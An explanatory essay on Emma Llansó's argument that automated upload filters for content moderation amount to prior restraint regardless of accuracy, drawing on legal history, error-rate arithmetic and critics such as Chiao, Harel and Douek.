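# Emma Llansó's argument that AI content filtering cannot escape the prior-restraint problem

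## Llansó's claim and the filters it concerns

Websites that host users' posts, from Facebook and YouTube to small discussion forums, enforce rules about what people may publish. This is called content moderation. In its familiar form, a company takes down a published post after someone complains or software flags it. An upload filter is an automated tool that screens posts before publication and can block them from ever reaching an audience.

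In April 2020 Emma Llansó, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, published a commentary on these filters in the journal *Big Data & Society*. *No amount of "AI" in content moderation will solve filtering's prior-restraint problem* (2020) argues that screening posts before publication is prior restraint, however accurate the screening is. A prior restraint is a restriction on expression that applies before publication, or before a final ruling that the expression is unlawful. Courts in the United States and Europe treat such restrictions with particular suspicion. If Llansó is right, engineers cannot remove the objection to upload filters by building better ones.

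The premises behind the claim, given below, are a reconstruction based on a working paper that Llansó wrote with three researchers from Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law two months before the 2020 article, on her other writings, and on scholars who cite the article.

### Llansó's path to the argument

Llansó earned a law degree at Yale and joined CDT in 2009 on a fellowship named for the First Amendment, according to *Emma Llansó*, a short biography from the Family Online Safety Institute. By 2020 she directed CDT's Free Expression Project, which campaigned for laws that protect online speech. She also worked on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for transparency and accountability in content moderation, according to her Tech Policy Press profile. She wrote as an advocate, but had spent years on the technical detail.

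One of Llansó's early objections was more about centralisation than timing. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist images and videos that broke their rules. Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content* that the companies expected the database to help them flag such files when users tried to publish them. The next day, in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent*, Llansó warned that governments would press the companies to add other kinds of material. She thought the companies' promise not to remove matches automatically was important, because without a review at each company, one firm's mistake would spread quickly to all the others.

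CDT studied the software itself in 2017, examining tools that classify the text of posts. In the conference version of *Mixed Messages?*, Duarte, Llanso and Loup (2018) argued that policymakers were wrong to expect machines to do on a large scale the nuanced reading that people do on a small one. CDT's summary of *Mixed Messages?* (2018) listed five limits, including that tools become less reliable outside the setting they were trained for and are likely to be less accurate on the speech of minority groups. The authors wanted people to review whatever the software flagged. These arguments all rest on the software's errors, so better software could in principle answer them.

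By 2019 the shared database was a flagship project of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which the same four companies had launched in 2017. After a series of mass shootings, Facebook described plans to expand the forum's role. Llansó replied in a Wired essay, *Platforms Want Centralized Censorship. That Should Scare You*, that the internet serves free expression because many platforms each control their own content. She added that schemes like GIFCT exist partly to prevent broader regulation.

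In the February 2020 working paper *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues wrote that to pre-judge content automatically and prohibit its posting is "the very definition of prior restraint". They listed this problem separately from error and bias, and recommended that no law require automated moderation. Two months later, Llansó made the same point in the title of her own article.

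In *Do You See What I See?*, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) extended the 2017 study's work on text to images, audio and video. They also concluded that the law should never require automated filtering, again because of the tools' weaknesses, such as poor handling of context and of files altered to escape detection. Llansó thus continued to object that filters make too many mistakes, but the 2020 article differs in that its thesis does not depend on this objection.

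### How a post passes through an upload filter

Suppose a user uploads a photograph with a caption, and the platform has not yet shown either to anyone. Platforms combine their tools in different ways, but a filter that used the two main techniques in turn would work roughly as follows.

Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint, or hash, with those of files already identified as prohibited. The hash is a compact numerical value that an algorithm called a hash function computes from the file. If the function is cryptographic, changing a single pixel of an image produces a different hash, so a trivial edit defeats the check. Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes. Llansó and colleagues explain that Microsoft's PhotoDNA, a perceptual system, first removes the colour and scales every picture to the same dimensions. It then divides the picture into a grid and computes the hash from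 how brightness changes within each square. The software searches a reference database for hashes close enough to count as a match, using a threshold the operator sets in advance.

This method can only find what somebody has already put in the database. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children maintains one such database for images of child sexual abuse. By 2016 more than 50 companies used PhotoDNA, and by August 2020 thirteen took part in GIFCT's hash-sharing consortium, according to Llansó's 2020 Techdirt essay on smaller platforms, *Content Moderation Knowledge Sharing Shouldn't Be A Backdoor To Cross-Platform Censorship*. Just Security reported that GIFCT's database had by then grown to more than 300,000 distinct hashes.

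If the photograph matches nothing, it goes to a classifier, a model that predicts whether new content belongs to a prohibited category. Developers typically train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, for instance as "hate speech" or "not hate speech", and the model learns which features distinguish the groups. A classifier for nudity may combine the share of skin-coloured pixels with the presence of faces and the distribution of body parts. A separate language model can assess the caption. Each model produces a prediction, often as a score, and the operator chooses the score at which the platform will act.

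The platform can now publish the post, block it, or hold it for human review. A held post stays invisible until a moderator has reviewed it, so it will appear late even if it is approved. Vargas Penagos, in *The digital prior restraint* (2025), a legal study that cites Llansó's article, also mentions milder outcomes, such as labelling a post or letting a copyright holder earn money from an unauthorised upload.

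Vargas Penagos argues that whether a tool is an upload filter depends on when a platform uses it, not on whether it works by hashing or classification. Moderation is ex ante if it happens before a post appears and ex post if it happens afterward. Under the 2016 agreement, the companies could check the same list of hashes against files already on their servers and against new uploads, but only the check on new uploads could work as an upload filter. By this test, a crude list of banned words is an upload filter if a website applies it before displaying a comment, while an advanced classifier that only searches posts that are already public is not. Human moderators can also work ex ante, but "upload filter" refers only to automated tools.

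Vargas Penagos does not apply the timing test entirely consistently. The study's table of upload-filtering tools includes software that scans viewers' comments on a live stream for signs that the stream infringes copyright, which it can do only once the stream is public.

Upload filters are in everyday use. TikTok's transparency report for the second half of 2024 describes automated technology that reviews uploads first and is meant to catch violations before other people see them. Google reported in February 2025 that it used a fingerprinting system called Content ID to scan for copyrighted works, and hashes to scan for child abuse images and terrorist content. Vargas Penagos collected both examples from reports that EU law requires from very large platforms.

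Any such tool can produce false positives, where it marks permitted content as prohibited, and false negatives, where it misses prohibited content. When the blogging site Tumblr banned nudity and sexual content, its software produced a wide variety of false positives, and a detector that relies on skin tones can mistake a desert for a body. Hash matching has a low rate of such errors in the narrow sense, but the database itself can be wrong. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recounts that in 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body, mistakenly added the cover of a Scorpions album to its list of child abuse imagery, and internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry. That block stopped people from reading the page, whereas a similar mistake in a hash database would stop every copy of the image from being uploaded.

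A single figure for "accuracy" conceals how these mistakes are distributed. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million uploads are terrorist propaganda. A tool that approves everything is right 999,000 times, which makes it 99.9% accurate, and it has caught nothing. Shenkman and colleagues therefore prefer two other measures:

- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). It gives the share of flagged posts that really are prohibited.
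- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). It gives the share of prohibited posts that the filter finds.

Precision matters most to someone whose lawful post a platform has blocked. A government that wants terrorist videos removed will care more about recall. Lowering the score at which a classifier blocks posts usually raises recall and reduces precision.

The evidence on how well classifiers perform is dated because it comes from the tools of 2017 to 2021. The language model that Llansó and colleagues described as regularly outperforming its predecessors was OpenAI's GPT-2, which is very weak by today's standards. The age of the evidence matters a good deal for the argument from error but much less for the claim about prior restraint.

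### The promises and proposals of 2019 and 2020

Filters appeal to companies partly because moderators are few compared with the posts they must review. In her 2020 essay for Techdirt, Llansó wrote that YouTube had ten thousand moderators and Facebook fifteen thousand, while smaller sites hosting millions of posts had ten, five or even one. One small company said at a GIFCT event in 2019 that it wanted a ready-made list of hashes because it had no capacity to moderate content itself. Just Security pointed out that such a company can use the list to block files before they appear. In 2016 Llansó had valued the promise that other companies would review each match for themselves, but that promise means little at a company with nobody to do the reviewing.

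Large companies presented early blocking as an achievement. Vargas Penagos quotes a claim made at a US House of Representatives hearing in October 2019 that platforms' technology stopped content "before a single human user has ever been able to access it". Earlier that year, after the massacre in Christchurch, New Zealand, YouTube had suspended human review to remove copies of the attack video faster. Another article in Just Security argued that this might have been right for Christchurch but should not become the rule for all takedowns. When the COVID-19 pandemic forced companies to send their moderators home, they relied on automation more widely. Takedowns rose dramatically while the tools detected far less of the questionable content, according to press coverage that Shenkman and colleagues cite.

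Governments were meanwhile moving from encouraging filtering towards requiring it. The European Union adopted its Copyright Directive in April 2019. Article 17 requires commercial hosting services to get licences for the protected works that their users upload. Verfassungsblog's *Urheberrechtsreform und Upload-Filter* (2020) explains that a service that fails to get a licence can escape liability if it keeps the work off its site in line with high industry standards, which in practice means using filters. According to Wikimedia Deutschland, thousands of mainly young people had marched against upload filters across Germany before the vote. Andrus Ansip, a vice-president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that big platforms already used the filters and that rejecting the reform would not remove them.

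The Commission's proposal on terrorist content went further. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2019), it would have let national authorities, possibly the police rather than a court, order any platform to remove material within one hour, and would have required even small platforms to build upload filters. Early drafts called this duty "proactive measures" and cited GIFCT's database as an example. The European Parliament struck out the provision, holding that a duty to filter proactively conflicted with existing EU law, which bars governments from making platforms screen everything users post for unlawful material (general monitoring). HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, welcomed the change. But the EU did not adopt the final regulation until April 2021, so the matter was still open when Llansó's article appeared. In the United States, she saw a similar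 aim in the EARN IT Act, a bill that would in effect have required platforms to use tools like PhotoDNA.

Others had connected filters with prior restraint before Llansó. Heldt asked in *Upload-Filters* (2019) how German and European law on censorship applies when a private company deletes posts under an agreement with the state. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, and others raised the prior-restraint objection during the copyright debate. Llansó directed her objection at a particular line of reasoning about progress in AI.

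Llansó and colleagues set out that reasoning in the working paper. In the early years of the commercial web, American and European lawmakers considered making platforms filter for illegal content but decided against it, because filters were imprecise and would have blocked too much lawful speech. Two decades later, legislators were reopening the question, partly because they assumed the technology had become more sophisticated. They reasoned that if suitable filters exist, a platform that refuses to use them is negligent. Llansó and colleagues answered that deploying filters without regard for the harm they do could be negligent too. That answer still depends on how much harm filters cause, and someone who opposed mandates only because filters were imprecise would have to concede more as they improved. The charge of prior restraint concerns when a filter acts, which greater precision does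 not change.

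## What prior restraint is and why the law distrusts it

Lawyers argued for centuries before upload filters existed about whether to restrict speech before or after publication. Suppose a woman writes a leaflet falsely accusing her town's mayor of taking bribes. Under subsequent punishment, a penalty or liability that follows publication, she can print and distribute it. The mayor then sues for libel, a court hears both sides, and she pays damages. Under prior restraint, she must show the text to an official before she prints it. The official refuses permission, and the public never reads the accusation.

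Both methods enforce the same rule against false accusations. The Yale law professor Thomas Emerson, in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955), therefore described the American doctrine as a limit on form rather than substance. A government may be allowed to punish a publication but not to block it in advance, so an objection to prior restraint can succeed even when the leaflet itself deserves no protection. The two methods overlap, since fear of a lawsuit may also keep the woman silent, but Emerson thought their effects on public debate could be quite different.

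### Licensing and injunctions

Under a licensing system, an official must approve each work before anyone may publish it, and publishing without approval is an offence whatever the work contains. In March 1526 an English church court summoned the printer Thomas Berthelet over a bishop's sermon that supported burning heretical books. The authorities had little reason to object to the content. According to Meyerson's *The Neglected History of the Prior Restraint Doctrine* (2001), Berthelet's offence was printing the sermon before the bishop could check and approve it.

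Henry VIII extended licensing to all books in 1538. The Licensing Act of 1662 capped the number of master printers at twenty and gave officials sweeping powers to search houses and shops. Parliament let the system lapse in 1695. Emerson quotes the historian Macaulay, who found that the House of Commons had complained of extortion, trade restrictions and searches of people's homes, but had not mentioned the principle of unlicensed printing. Prosecutions for seditious libel, the crime of attacking the government in print, then became more frequent and more severe. In the eighteenth century the jurist William Blackstone wrote that the liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications", though he held that anyone who published illegal matter still had to face the consequences.

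An injunction here is a court order that forbids a person to publish something. A judge can punish anyone who disobeys it with a fine or prison for contempt of court. Both sides normally argue their case before a court issues an injunction, whereas a licensing official often decides without a hearing. Vargas Penagos points out that the official may also take the blame if approved material later causes harm, which is a good reason to refuse in doubtful cases. Emerson counted newspaper taxes, registration duties and loyalty tests for jobs as looser kinds of restraint, but he built his argument mainly on licensing.

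### What Blasi and Emerson held against it

In 1981 the American law professor Vincent Blasi asked what licensing and injunctions have in common that might make both worse than punishment after speech. Vargas Penagos draws three reasons from Blasi's article.

One objection to prior restraint is that the speaker has to take the initiative. Someone who wants to hand out a leaflet must apply for a licence, or ask a court to lift or change an injunction, and some people will give up. The burden can also fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Bambauer (2012), in *Orwell's Armchair*, describes how American authorities seized ten domain names in February 2011 in an operation against child abuse images. About 84,000 unrelated websites shared one of those names. Visitors to William Walsh's blog about his family and hobbies found a notice about child pornography offences in its place. The authorities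 had not warned the company that ran the domain, and they returned it three days later, after strong protests. Bambauer argues that the seizure in effect made the owners prove their innocence to go on publishing.

Delay is another of Blasi's reasons. If the leaflet is about a vote on Tuesday, even an approval is worthless when it comes on Wednesday.

Blasi also objected to what he called "adjudication in the abstract". A court that hears the mayor's libel suit can ask who read the leaflet, whether they believed it and what the mayor lost, while an official who reads a draft has to guess. Bendor (1999), in *Prior Restraint, Incommensurability, and the Constitutionalism of Means*, rejected this objection, arguing that many speech offences require no proof of actual damage, so a criminal court may be judging in the abstract too. The harm is also often plain from the text, as when an article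 reveals a military secret, and an order about one particular text is in some ways less abstract than a statute, which describes forbidden speech only generally. Bendor's reply is stronger for secrets, where the disclosure is itself the harm, than for a speech that might provoke a riot, because the outcome then depends on an audience that has not yet heard it. Bendor accepted the argument from delay, and called it the only serious constitutional obstacle to prior restraints.

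Emerson's account is narrower than Blasi's but more detailed. He compared licensing by government officials with prosecution after the event:

| | Licensing | Prosecution after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Speech under examination | Everything in the field, harmless or not | Works that draw a complaint or a prosecutor's attention |
| Effort needed to suppress | A stroke of the pen | Time, money and staff for a trial |
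| Decision-maker | An official, with limited review by courts | A court, often with a jury |
| Protection for the speaker | Few formal safeguards | Presumption of innocence, strict rules of evidence, a heavy burden of proof on the government |
| Public scrutiny | Little, and often no published reasons | The publicity of a trial |

Emerson thought the incentives of the people who run a licensing system were perhaps its most significant feature. "The function of the censor is to censor", he wrote, and a censor's career depends on finding things to suppress. Prosecutors feel some of the same pressure, but they rarely spend all their time on a single kind of offence. Licensing is also easier to enforce. To convict someone of publishing without permission, the government has to prove only that they had no permission, not that the work was harmful.

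Some publishers nevertheless prefer a licensing system, because they learn whether they may publish something before they risk a penalty. Emerson acknowledged this appeal and noted that it had helped persuade the American film and comic-book industries to set up private censorship. He answered that a system that gives cautious publishers certainty also means the public hears less from bolder speakers who would have taken the risk. He admitted that harsh, ruthlessly enforced punishments could suppress more speech than a licensing office would, but argued from history and what he called common experience that licensing normally suppresses more in an open society. He also said that nobody seemed to have made an adequate study of how censors think.

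### The American presumption and its safeguards

The US Supreme Court first struck down a law as a prior restraint in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota statute let courts shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly, had alleged that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging while law enforcement did little about it. After nine issues the county attorney sued, and a state court permanently barred the publishers from producing a newspaper of that kind.

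The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this violated the First Amendment. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that falsely accused officials can sue for libel but cannot have the newspaper suppressed. He allowed for "exceptional cases", such as publishing troop movements in wartime, obscenity and incitement to violence. Emerson found this list poorly reasoned because Hughes never explained why obscene material should be easier to block than defamatory material.

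In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that pressed distributors to stop selling certain books, the Court wrote that any system of prior restraint bears "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". The government can overcome the presumption, but it failed in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts accept some other restraints more readily. Judges routinely grant injunctions against copyright infringement, as Bendor notes, and cities may require permits for parades. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* explains that these permit systems are valid if the official's discretion covers only the time, place and manner of the event.

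American law tolerates some licensing of content, on strict conditions. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court held that the board's decision and a court's review of it must both come promptly. Otherwise, Bendor explains, the cinema may show the film even if the First Amendment does not protect it. The Court also required the censor, rather than the cinema, to go to court and prove that the film was unprotected. These rules address two of the complaints that Blasi later made by limiting the delay and moving the burden of initiative from the speaker to the state. Concern about delay dates back at least to 1546, when Henry VIII's government gave its censors two days to decide on each book.

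Nunziato (2011), in *How (Not) to Censor*, applied the same thinking to the filters that many governments use to block websites. She proposed that any government using such a filter should define the forbidden speech precisely, tell the people affected what was blocked and why, and offer them a quick appeal to a court. Countries disagree about which speech to ban, but she thought they might still agree on procedures like these.

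### Stricter and looser rules elsewhere

The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among states in the Americas, is stricter than the US Constitution. Article 13 forbids prior censorship and allows only liability after publication. The one exception is that states may, by law, censor public entertainments in advance, but only to regulate access to them for the moral protection of children and adolescents. A state can therefore keep children out of a film but cannot ban it for adults.

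The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on free expression, has no separate rule on prior restraint. Article 19 allows restrictions that the law provides for and that are necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting national security or other people's rights. As UN special rapporteur, David Kaye applied this test to the EU's copyright reform in a March 2019 statement that Vargas Penagos cites. He considered the pressure on platforms to filter before publication neither necessary nor proportionate as a response to copyright infringement. A special rapporteur's opinion does not bind states, and this one depended on whether filtering was justified, which leaves more room for argument than a flat prohibition would.

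The European Court of Human Rights also decides case by case. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), two newspapers challenged injunctions that had stopped them from reporting allegations in *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. Article 19, a free-speech organisation, asked the Court to adopt the American approach. The Court refused, holding that the European Convention on Human Rights does not prohibit prior restraints as such, but that their dangers call for "the most careful scrutiny", particularly where the press is concerned, because news can lose its value when delayed. It accepted the injunctions up to the book's publication in the United States, but found that keeping them in place afterwards, when anyone could read the book, violated the Convention.

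Heldt derives several conditions from the Court's later judgments. A restraint must not amount to a complete ban on publication, the information must not be highly topical, and a court must be able to rule quickly and settle any complex questions of fact and law. Germany's constitution is stricter in one respect because it bans censorship absolutely, but most German lawyers understand "censorship" there to mean only a duty to submit work to a state agency before producing or distributing it.

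In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court added a test of how much information a restriction blocks. Turkish authorities had temporarily blocked all of Google Sites, a website-hosting service, because one page was allegedly unlawful. The Court found that this violated the right to free expression. Vargas Penagos explains that in digital cases the Court now considers whether a measure makes large amounts of information inaccessible and so harms internet users who have nothing to do with the dispute.

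### Jeffries's objection

American critics have long doubted that "prior restraint" is a useful category. In 1983 the law professor John Calvin Jeffries concluded, in a passage that Meyerson quotes, that it "no longer warrants use as an independent category of First Amendment analysis". Courts had applied the label so widely and inconsistently that it obscured the real issues. The main problem is that it covers both licensing and injunctions. A licensing office examines everybody's work, while an injunction comes from a judge and affects only the parties to a case. The encyclopedia article *Prior Restraint and Censorship* observes that injunctions lack many of the worst vices of wholesale licensing, although the Supreme Court condemns both as prior restraints.

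*Near* itself illustrates the difficulty. The publishers of the *Saturday Press* did not need approval for their next issue and would have faced a penalty only after printing another scandalous one. The four dissenting judges thought it fanciful to compare this with the old licensing laws. Emerson conceded that the Minnesota law was, on paper, a system of subsequent punishment, but he defended the ruling on practical grounds. He argued that because a single judge could jail the publishers without a jury for breaking a vague order, any sensible publisher would have cleared doubtful articles with that judge first. This is plausible, but much the same could be said of a vague criminal law with heavy penalties.

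Scordato (1989) proposed a different remedy, which was to confine the doctrine to literal restraints, such as the physical seizure of printed copies. Mayton (1982), in *Toward a Theory of First Amendment Process*, argued that a preference for later punishment can itself reduce free speech, because a criminal statute threatens everyone while an injunction threatens one speaker. Meyerson replied that nobody can calculate whether a weak threat to many people silences more speech than a strong threat to a few. He would keep the doctrine because, once the law may punish some speech, speakers need procedural protection against officials who misjudge which speech is punishable.

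If Jeffries is right, a court can no longer condemn a measure just by calling it a prior restraint. Emerson's case against licensing still holds, because it rests on particular features of licensing rather than the label: officials inspect everything, speech stays unpublished until they approve it, they risk little by refusing, and courts play only a small part. The objection to delay also holds, and it applies to injunctions too. But a critic of upload filters must then show that the filters share these features, not just that they act before publication.

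## Why a more accurate filter is still a prior restraint

To show that upload filters share the objectionable features of licensing, Llansó's argument, as reconstructed, needs four premises:

1. An upload filter screens every post before anyone else can see it.
2. Screening posts in this way, with the power to block them, is prior restraint.
3. The objection to prior restraint concerns its timing and procedure as well as its errors.
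4. A more accurate filter makes fewer errors but does not change the timing or the procedure.

If these premises are true, some of the objection still applies no matter how good the software becomes. The premises don't establish how much of it applies, or whether that is enough to rule out a filter.

### How far a filter resembles a licence or an injunction

A filter screens everything almost by definition. Vargas Penagos quotes the legal scholar Giancarlo Frosio: "to filter unwanted content, all content must be monitored". A hash check on a holiday photograph is a very slight form of examination, but a platform must check every photograph to find the ones that match. Some monitoring is narrower, such as random checks or monitoring of particular users suspected of illegal activity. A filter confined to those users would not examine anyone else's content, so the premise that a filter screens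 everything holds only for filters that cover a whole platform.

Whether such screening is prior restraint depends on what one compares it with. Someone who posts on a social network uploads the post without applying for permission, usually without expecting any restriction, and the software decides at once. Vargas Penagos therefore considers filters closer to injunctions than to licensing. If the filter blocks her post, she must appeal to get it published, which causes delay. The burden of initiative falls on her, though she may know little about free-speech law and the appeals process differs between platforms. A post held for human review is also delayed, a point for which Vargas Penagos cites Llansó's article.

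The comparison with injunctions is somewhat too generous to filters, because an injunction normally follows a hearing and binds only the parties. A filter blocks posts without a hearing and covers every user, as a licensing office does. A filter also suppresses speech with very little effort, one of Emerson's main complaints about licensing. His point that censors have a career interest in suppressing speech does not apply to software, but the company that sets the filter's threshold has its own incentives, sometimes including legal pressure.

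Vargas Penagos counts every restriction before a final ruling as prior restraint, which makes the second premise easier to accept but less useful. Platforms routinely remove posts without any court ruling, so even a takedown a week after publication would be a prior restraint, and the term would no longer distinguish upload filters from ordinary moderation. Llansó's argument is stronger if it relies only on the fact that a filter acts before publication.

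### What accuracy changes

Suppose users upload 100 million posts a day to a platform, of which 0.1% are prohibited and the rest are lawful. The filter catches 99% of the 100,000 prohibited posts, or 99,000, and misses 1,000. The number of lawful posts it blocks depends on its false-positive rate, the share of lawful posts it wrongly marks as prohibited.

| False-positive rate | Lawful posts blocked each day | Lawful share of all blocks | Posts screened before publication |
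|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 50.2% | 100 million |
| 0.001% | 999 | 1.0% | 100 million |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | 100 million |

At the highest error rate, the filter is right about 99.9% of all posts, yet half of the posts it blocks are lawful, because lawful posts outnumber prohibited ones by 999 to one. Cutting the rate to 0.001% lets almost 99,000 more lawful posts through each day. Anyone who objects to filters because of their mistakes should welcome that, but the platform still screens all 100 million posts before publishing them.

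Real figures are harder to interpret. Vargas Penagos cites Meta's enforcement report for October to December 2024, in which Meta reported acting on 66.6 million pieces of Facebook content under its policy on adult nudity and sexual activity. Users appealed against 3.1 million of these decisions. Meta restored 1.39 million items, about 1.3 million after an appeal and 92,700 without one. The restored items amount to roughly 2% of all the actions, or 15,000 a day, and about four in ten appeals succeeded. The 2% corresponds to the lawful share of blocks in the table, not to the false-positive rate, and it probably understates the errors because some users with good grounds for an appeal will not have appealed. The figures also combine blocks at upload with removals after publication, so they do not show how many restored items had never been visible.

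Vargas Penagos uses these numbers to argue that even a low error rate can affect millions of posts. The problem arises in moderation both before and after publication, but it is worse before publication because a filter can suppress posts that nobody has ever seen. This is a good reason to distrust the filters of 2024, but the argument still depends on filters making mistakes.

The fourth premise also needs qualifying. Two of Blasi's three reasons, delay and the burden of initiative, apply mainly to people whose posts a filter blocks or holds. If the filter never makes a mistake and decides instantly, no lawful speaker has to wait or appeal. Greater accuracy therefore removes much of the procedural objection along with the errors. But software still examines everybody's speech and decides before a post has had any effect, without a hearing or any public record of what it blocked.

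Greater accuracy may even make the monitoring worse. Llansó and colleagues pointed out that a tool could classify posts more accurately with information about the speaker and the relationship between sender and recipient, but that using this information significantly reduces privacy. They also noted that the people who label a classifier's training examples may disagree about what counts as hate speech, or even as spam. For such categories, a false-positive rate of zero would mean only that the filter never flagged a post that its operator's chosen labels marked as acceptable.

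### Who is wronged by a perfect filter?

A defender of filters might argue that no one has a right to complain about the filter in the bottom row of the table. It blocks only posts that the law or the platform may rightly ban, so the people it stops had no right to publish them, and everyone else's posts appear at once. Waiting to punish offenders afterwards would mean more victims and more punishment.

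Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, examine this reasoning by imagining a magic button. Suppose A is about to assault B, and pressing the button would painlessly make A lose interest. Pressing it seems plainly right, because it spares B an injury and A a prison sentence. Now suppose the button would stop every assault and never make a mistake. Chiao and Harel think it is reasonable to hesitate before pressing it. Canadian law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, which covers an unrequested hug or pat on the back. Nobody ordinarily prosecutes these, but a button that enforced the definition perfectly would prevent them all. Similarly, a filter can apply a rule without error and still block posts that nobody had good reason to ban.

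The defender can reply by assuming that the rule is perfect too. But rules about speech change, partly because people break them. Chiao and Harel mention Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat, and the protesters whom British police arrested for opposing the monarchy after Queen Elizabeth's death in 2022. Violations like these make people argue about whether a rule should be kept. Someone whose post never appears will find it harder to start that argument and can only appeal to the company's own rule-makers. Chiao and Harel conclude that "perfect prevention impairs learning and robust discourse". Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?* (2024) raised the related worry that language models might become "too reliable" and give repressive governments a more efficient way to silence dissent.

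This answer concedes to the defender that the author of the blocked post may have suffered no wrong, since the benefit Chiao and Harel describe is to society and, they say, does not depend on anyone having a right to break the rule. The benefit also depends on violations staying visible long enough for people to notice them. Chiao and Harel acknowledge that very fast removal after a complaint is formally ex post but close to ex ante in practice. A platform that deletes a post within seconds gives the public almost as little to argue about as one that blocks it.

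Gillespie (2020) expressed a similar doubt in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, published in the same journal as Llansó's article. Gillespie wrote that even if companies could automate moderation effectively, it is not clear that they should, although the enormous size of platforms makes automation seem desirable or even inevitable.

Chiao and Harel do support filters when the speech is tightly defined, the stakes are high, and the norm is stable and widely shared. Their examples include posts that encourage someone to commit suicide, where a missed post could be disastrous and a mistaken block usually suppresses only speech of little value. Volume also matters, because users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and a complaints system that cannot keep up leaves victims without a practical remedy. A filter that sometimes blocks innocent posts may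 then do less harm overall, even if each wrongful block is worse than each missed violation. Chiao and Harel are much warier of filters for "misinformation", and suggest imagining that people with very different views have taken over the filter.

### Douek's case for judging systems by their error rates

In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) argues that platforms cannot treat every post as a separate free-speech case. Douek calls the older approach "posts-as-trumps" because it let a speaker's interest in publishing a post outweigh most other interests, and proposes replacing it with two principles, proportionality and probability. Proportionality means requiring stronger justification for more severe restrictions and favoring the least restrictive measure that works. Probability means accepting that a large platform will make mistakes and deciding openly how many and which kinds to tolerate.

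Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical face masks, announced in March 2020, shows why Douek thinks platforms cannot avoid choosing which errors to make. The company's automated systems blocked volunteers who were organising to sew masks for medical workers, while scammers' advertisements still got through. Loosening the filter to spare the volunteers would have let more scammers through, and tightening it would have blocked more volunteers. Platforms made the same kind of choice when they relied more on automation during the pandemic, accepting more wrongful removals because the alternative was to leave up more harmful misinformation.

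Under Douek's approach, a false-positive rate of 0.001% might be acceptable for one kind of content and too high for another. Prior restraint becomes one of the drawbacks to weigh rather than a separate objection, so a filter is not ruled out just because it acts before publication. The timing still matters, because a platform can also label a post, limit its spread or remove it later. If one of those measures would work nearly as well, blocking the post in advance is not the least restrictive option.

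Llansó and colleagues pointed out that statistical tests measure a tool's overall performance, whereas fundamental-rights law is mostly concerned with whether a particular decision was justified. Someone whose post is among the 999 wrongly blocked in a day is not helped by the filter's correct handling of the other 99.9 million. Douek replies, correctly, that no legal system guarantees anyone an accurate decision, but courts usually give people a hearing before they decide.

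### Child abuse images, spam and a journalist's video

Llansó and colleagues wrote that people broadly accept pre-screening for child abuse material, spam and malware, but urged caution about applying the same logic to other speech.

Filters for known child abuse images are the easiest to justify. Hash matching can find these images without interpreting new posts. Sharing one gravely wrongs the child, later punishment cannot undo that wrong, and it is hard to imagine the norm against sharing them changing. Yet such a filter acts before publication, so it is a prior restraint by Llansó's definition. Calling a filter a prior restraint is therefore not enough to show that it is unacceptable.

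The case is weaker when software has to assess new pictures. Chiao and Harel mention a grandparent whose photograph of a newborn triggers the filter, and Facebook's censorship of the famous picture of Kim Phuc, a girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. They still suggest that the public rule on child pornography can remain vague while platforms work out the details privately. This is hard to reconcile with their condition that rules for prevention should be tight.

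Spam does not meet that condition either, and the stakes of a single unwanted advertisement are low. The argument for filtering spam is that there is so much of it and that most mistakes do little harm. Douek reports that Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, or more than 2.4 billion including spam and fake accounts. No system could hold individual hearings on that many items, and without filtering the service would become unusable for everyone else. Douek's approach explains this exception better than Chiao and Harel's conditions do.

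Suppose a journalist includes part of a terrorist group's video in a news report, and the footage matches a hash in a shared database. Douek gives this as a typical false positive, because the context changes the meaning of the footage. More precise hash matching would not help, since the match is correct. The filter would have to assess the whole report, or hold it until a person could, by which time the news might be out of date. Publishing before review is also risky. After the Christchurch massacre, Facebook found at least 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video, altered to evade detection.

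Llansó's objection is strongest here, because the rule is hard to define and a wrongful block can do serious damage. Some of the footage may also be evidence. In 2026, EFF, an American digital-rights group, quoted a Human Rights Watch warning that nobody knows how much potential evidence of serious crimes automated removals have destroyed. If a platform removes a video after publication, other people may at least have seen it or saved a copy, but a filter that blocks the upload prevents both.

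### What language models improve

A language model can read the journalist's report as well as check the footage, so it could correct some of the mistakes that hash matching cannot avoid. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann and Turk (2026) describe growing interest in using such models for moderation, with the promise of outperforming human moderators. Cost, bias and weaker performance outside English have limited the models' independent use, but they note that people expect these problems to become negligible as models improve. Neumann and Turk think that even then, a platform would not have complete control over how a model applies the rules written into its prompt.

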